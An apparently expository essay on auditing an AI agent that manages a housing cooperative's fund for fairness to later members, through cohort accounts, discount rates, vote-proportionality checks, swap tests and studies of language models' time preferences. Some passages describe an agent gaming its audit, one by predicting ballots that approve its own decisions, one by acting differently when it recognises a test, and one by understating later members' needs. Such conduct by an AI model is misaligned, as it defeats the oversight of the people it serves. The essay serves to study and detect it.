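A is the fund's value today. N₁ is what current members will receive from the fund minus what they will still pay in, and N₂ is the same figure for everyone who joins later. Both are present values at the fund's rate of return, and the formula holds only if all the money is eventually spent. Suppose the cooperative has 1,000,000, and current households will pay in 800,000 more and receive repairs worth 2,100,000. N₁ is then 1,300,000, so N₂ is 1,000,000 − 1,300,000 = −300,000, and later households will have to pay in 300,000 more than they get back.

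Dutch pension funds have to make calculations of this kind. A law that took effect in July 2023 gives them until January 2028 to move to new contracts, and most will convert existing pension rights into personal pots. Under the old system, members of all ages paid the same percentage of salary and earned pension rights at the same rate. That favoured older workers, because money paid in at 25 has longer to grow. At 3 per cent a year, 1,000 paid in at 25 grows to about 3,460 by age 67, while 1,000 paid in at 60 grows to 1,230. Young workers accepted this because they expected to benefit later. Changing the system therefore hurts people in mid-career, who have paid the subsidy but will not receive it.

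The plan for each Dutch pension transition must show how every age group fares. Planners must compare each cohort's net benefit under the old and new rules. Net benefit is the market value of the cohort's future pension payments minus the market value of its future contributions. Changing the rules doesn't create money, so if one cohort's net benefit rises, another's must fall, and the losing cohort may be people who have not joined yet. The plan must also show expected pensions, because a cohort can keep the same net benefit while taking on more risk.

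The result can depend heavily on the discount rate. Suppose every household pays the cooperative 10,000 when it joins, and the agent carries out a large repair programme in 2025. The last three columns show what each household gained or lost, valued at the date it joined and adjusted for inflation.

| Joined | Repairs received in 2025 | Net at 1% | Net at 2% | Net at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 14,000 | +2,060 | +400 | −1,010 |
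| 2020 | 11,000 | +470 | −40 | −510 |
| 2025 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The oldest cohort did best at 1 per cent and worst at 3 per cent. If the fund earned 3 per cent after inflation, the 2010 households have good reason to complain, because their 10,000 had grown to nearly 15,600 by the time they received 14,000 worth of repairs.

The fund's return is a natural discount rate for comparing payments of money, but people may disagree about how to value benefits to later generations. *What is the general Welfare?* describes how much the choice of rate mattered in climate economics. Unlike the Stern Review, the economist William Nordhaus used a relatively high rate and concluded that policy should move moderately and slowly.

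*Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) describes a way to choose a policy without agreeing on one discount rate. Researchers considered every rate in the range that economists had used and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a policy is than the best one available at a given rate.

An auditor could apply this to the cooperative's choice between a new roof for 600,000 and eight patches for 100,000 each, one every five years.

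| Discount rate | Present value of eight patches | Cheaper option | Regret from choosing the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800,000 | New roof | 200,000 |
| 1% | 677,000 | New roof | 77,000 |
| 2% | 580,000 | Patches | 20,000 |
| 4% | 445,000 | Patches | 155,000 |

If the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 4 per cent, the new roof has the smaller maximum regret, at 155,000 against 200,000 for the patches. If the range is 1 to 4 per cent, the patches have the smaller maximum regret, at 77,000 against 155,000. The auditor therefore still has to defend the choice of range, and should publish the accounts at several rates so that members can see whether the conclusion depends on the rate.

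### Auditing a finished series of votes

Financial accounts don't capture shared decisions well, such as the colour of a stairwell. For these, an auditor can check whether each group of members got its way about as often as its size warranted. Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025) prove in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* that this can be very hard, even though the record of votes is complete.

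An auditor can quickly check a single group's complaint by comparing the group's wins with its proportional claim. Checking every possible group is hard, because ten voters can form 1,023 groups and 100 households can form about 10³⁰.

Elkind and colleagues show that this check is "coNP-complete" even for justified representation, the weakest of the standard requirements, and even with only three options. Anyone can quickly confirm a violation once someone points out the group, but no known method can quickly rule out violations in every case. Their proof starts from another hard problem, finding a given number of people in a social network who all know each other. They create a voter for each person and choose the approvals so that a group agrees in every round exactly when its members all know each other. They also add other voters who win every round. Someone has a valid complaint only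 if the network contains a large enough group of people who all know each other, so a fast way to check for violations would also be a fast way to find such groups.

Checking is easy when there are few voters, because the auditor can examine every group. Elkind and colleagues also give a fast method for series in which options may be added but never removed, and voters never change their minds about the options available.

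*Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) avoids the difficulty by proposing a stronger requirement, FJR+, that is much easier to check. For each number of wins β, the auditor takes everyone who won fewer than β times and finds, for each round, the largest number of them who approved the same option. The auditor then adds up these numbers across all rounds and divides by the total number of voters. If the result is above β, somebody in the group should have had at least β wins, so the decisions fail. Extra conditions cover results exactly equal to β. The auditor doesn't need to check smaller groups of these people, because adding people to a group never lowers its counts.

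Suppose ten members hold twenty votes. Four of them win at most once each, and the other six win at least five times each. In twelve of the votes, three of the four wanted the same thing, and in the other eight, two of them did. Adding these counts gives 36 + 16 = 52, and dividing by the ten members gives 5.2. At least one of the four should therefore have won five times, so the check fails and identifies them as the group with the complaint. For 100 voters, 1,000 votes and five options, the check takes on the order of 5.5 million steps, which a laptop can handle easily.

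A series of decisions that passes FJR+ also satisfies all the usual requirements, including those that are hard to check directly. A series that fails may still satisfy them, so the auditor should look at the group's record before concluding that the agent treated the group unfairly.

Teh assumes that the same people belong throughout, but the method accepts blank ballots. An auditor could list everyone who ever belonged and leave their ballots blank for votes outside their stay, but that weakens the guarantee. Suppose ten households stay for sixty votes and always want the same option. If they are ten of 100 households and nobody moves, FJR+ requires six wins. If households come and go, and 150 live there at some point, it requires only four, although the ten were always a tenth of the voters present. The auditor could instead divide each round's count by the number of voters present in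 that round, but Teh's proof that a passing series of decisions always exists doesn't cover that version.

The check uses only the ballots and the outcomes, so it works whether a board or an AI agent made the decisions. Its result is only as reliable as the ballots, which Teh notes could come from a learned model of people's preferences. If the agent under review predicts the ballots itself, it could pass by predicting that members approve of whatever it has already decided.

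### The swap test

In a swap test, a reviewer exchanges two members' joining dates, keeps what each stands to gain or lose the same, and checks whether the agent's decision changes. This tests how the agent decides without waiting for accounts and voting records to show what happened to members, which may take decades.

The test follows from anonymity, the requirement that swapping which people get which outcomes leaves the evaluation unchanged. Suppose household P gains a if the agent chooses the first of two options, and household Q gains b if it chooses the second. P lives in the building now, and Q will arrive in eight years. If the agent gives a later member's welfare a weight of w, it chooses the first option when

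a > wb

After the swap, Q lives there now and P arrives in eight years, so the agent chooses the first option when

wa > b

If w is 1, both conditions become a > b, so the choice stays the same. If w is below 1 and P's stake is larger, the choice changes whenever w is less than b/a.

Suppose the cooperative can rebuild its entrance with either a ramp or a bicycle store at the same cost. The ramp would improve P's welfare by 3 points, and the store would improve Q's by 2. When P lives there now, an agent with a w of 0.6 values the ramp at 3 and the store at 1.2, so it chooses the ramp. After the swap, it values the ramp at 1.8 and the store at 2, so it chooses the store and fails the test.

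An agent with a w of 0.7 would value the ramp at 2.1 after the swap and pass the test, even though it also discounts later members. This case can detect only weights below two-thirds, which over eight years corresponds to a discount rate above about 5.2 per cent a year. Closer stakes make the test more sensitive. If P stands to gain 100 and Q 95, the test detects any weight below 0.95, or a discount rate above about 0.64 per cent a year.

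To hold the stakes fixed, both versions have to make the later household's arrival equally certain, since an agent may reasonably give a benefit less weight if nobody may be there to enjoy it. The ramp also has to last long enough to help P just as much in eight years' time. Past payments are harder to match, because a version of P who has not arrived yet cannot have paid charges for twenty years. The auditor has to leave such payments out of both versions or decide beforehand whether they are a good reason to favour P.

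A language model's answers also vary from run to run and with small changes in wording. *Right vs. Right* (2024) tested models on the same moral dilemmas in four wordings, and leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were consistent only 60 to 80 per cent of the time. The auditor should therefore run each version many times and also reword the original without swapping the dates. Suppose the agent chooses the ramp in 90 of 100 runs before the swap and 60 of 100 after it. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but if rewording alone also moves the figure by 30 points, the gap is not evidence that joining dates affect the agent's choice.

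An agent can pass the swap test by neglecting P and Q equally, so a pass does not show that either gets enough. An agent can also fail the test without breaching its duty. If a trust's founder told the trustees to favour the widow over her children, an agent that follows those instructions should fail when the widow and children are swapped.

### Changing the forecast and removing the spokesman

Another test changes only the number of people the agent expects to join. In the earlier plumbing example, trying a new firm on 50 members was worthwhile only if the agent would serve at least about 117 people. So the agent should refuse the trial if it expects to serve 100 people and approve it if it expects to serve 1,000. If it makes the same choice in both cases, it is ignoring later members or has fixed their number in advance.

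When the agent makes the forecast itself, the auditor can ask for it twice, once without saying what the forecast is for and once after explaining that a low figure would allow larger payments to present households. The forecast's purpose gives no information about how many people will move in, so the two forecasts should match.

The auditor can also rerun a decision without the future members' spokesman. Any facts in the spokesman's statement should go into a neutral appendix so that the agent has the same information both times. If the agent orders the new roof with the statement and the patch without it, the agent was responding to having an advocate and not just to the facts. In the experiment by Kamijo and colleagues, a spokesman made groups of people more restrained. If a spokesman affects an agent similarly, the post is an important safeguard, and the board could change the agent's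 decisions by abolishing it.

### Experiments on language models' patience

Several experiments have measured how language models weigh the present against the future, but most concern one person's money. *Right vs. Right* gave models dilemmas between short-term and long-term interests, and they chose the long term in about 84 per cent of cases.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between 1,000 dollars now and various amounts after one to sixty months, and worked out what sum at each delay a model valued as much as the immediate 1,000. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. People tend to discount in the same way, which can lead them to reverse their own plans. *EconEvals* (2025) had the model choose for a user between 100 dollars immediately and another sum later, which is closer to what an agent does when it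 manages somebody else's money. The paper calculated a yearly interest rate for each model whose choices were consistent enough.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. It measures impatience by k in the formula

V = M / (1 + kD)

where V is the present value of an amount M that arrives after D days. Claude and Gemini both had a k of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for an ordinary group of people. At those values, 100 dollars in 100 days is worth about 86 dollars now to the models and 43 to the people. When the researchers told two small Qwen models to answer as heroin users, k rose by about 60 per cent. An agent's patience may therefore depend on whom it thinks it is acting for.

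An agent can be patient about when one person receives money without being impartial between people. It can have a very low discount rate (k) and still spend the cooperative's whole fund on present households, for example by paying for improvements that they will enjoy over the next ten years. To test for impartiality, an experiment has to give the later benefit to a different person from the one who would receive the earlier benefit.

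Telling a model to consider the future may not help either. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) compared how much models discounted the future when told to focus on the future and when told to focus on the present. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok3-mini came close to shifting as intended, and some models, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more when told to focus on it. *Right vs. Right* had more success with explicit policies stating which value should come first, which guided models better than examples did. A board would therefore do better to write down a definite rule, such as equal weight for every cohort, and test whether the agent follows it.

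*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) came closer to the cooperative's problem by having groups of AI agents fish from a shared stock for twelve simulated months. Groups running GPT-4o, GPT-4o-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 kept the stock alive throughout. Those running GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B or any of the Llama and Qwen models tested did not, typically because they took more than 70 per cent of the fish in the first month. But the same agents stayed for all twelve months, so they benefited from their own restraint. Replacing the agents every month, as Hauser, Rand and colleagues did with groups of people, would test whether agents also leave enough for their successors.

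### Choosing between present and future people

*Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of how stories affect AI assistants, tested a direct trade-off between people alive today and future generations. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 sixteen open questions about moral priorities and had it make 24 choices between fictional charities. They then trained copies of it on 6,000 stories in which one character argued either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today. Small details, such as a Yale sweatshirt, linked that character to an elite or a less prestigious university.

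| Version of GPT-4.1 | Future-focused answers | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

The study's main finding was that the model moved towards the views of the elite characters. The second row is more worrying for an auditor, because neither view in those stories was linked to the more prestigious universities, yet the training raised the probability of choosing the future-focused charity from about 16 to 69 per cent. The answers to open questions hardly changed, so an auditor who had asked only those would have missed the shift. An operator should therefore repeat both kinds of test after every update, even one that seems unrelated to fairness between generations.

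The figures don't show whether GPT-4.1 was biased to begin with. A charity that feeds hungry children and one that reduces the risk of a distant catastrophe differ in how certain their benefits are and how many people they help, so the model could prefer the first for those reasons rather than because it helps people sooner. None of these experiments swapped who comes sooner and who comes later while keeping the stakes the same, as a swap test does. They also concerned future generations in general, whereas the cooperative's agent has to consider the next households in a particular building.

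### What the tests can miss

In real decisions the stakes are rarely equal, and the agent usually estimates them itself. An agent could treat P and Q alike when an auditor supplies the figures, yet still favour present households by underestimating what later ones will need. The auditor can test for this by asking the agent twice what a leaking roof would cost a household, once saying that the household lives there now and once that it will move in twenty years from now. If all other details are the same, the two estimates should match after adjusting for inflation.

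Later members cannot complain, so the usual warning signs will be missing. An auditor also cannot compare the agent's choices with what those members say they want, which Fulay and colleagues point out is how researchers mostly judge AI representatives.

Animals, like future people, cannot complain, and *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tested whether AI agents protect them when booking trips. An agent that booked at random would have scored 65 per cent. With default settings, none of the ten models scored higher, and nine scored significantly lower. Adding an ethical brand identity to the operator's instructions substantially improved all ten scores. These results don't show how the same models would treat future people, but they are a good reason to test what an agent books, buys or repairs instead of asking about its values.

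A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The travel study found no sign in any model's text that it had done so. That is reassuring, but a model could recognise a test without writing about it. The cooperative's auditor could make tests harder to spot by taking real repair requests, swapping the households' dates and mixing the altered requests into the agent's ordinary work. A person would stop any resulting orders before they reached a builder.

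The auditor should then compare the answers with the cohort accounts for the agent's real decisions. If the agent passes the swap tests but later cohorts keep losing in the accounts, the auditor should first examine the agent's forecasts and its estimates of those cohorts' needs.
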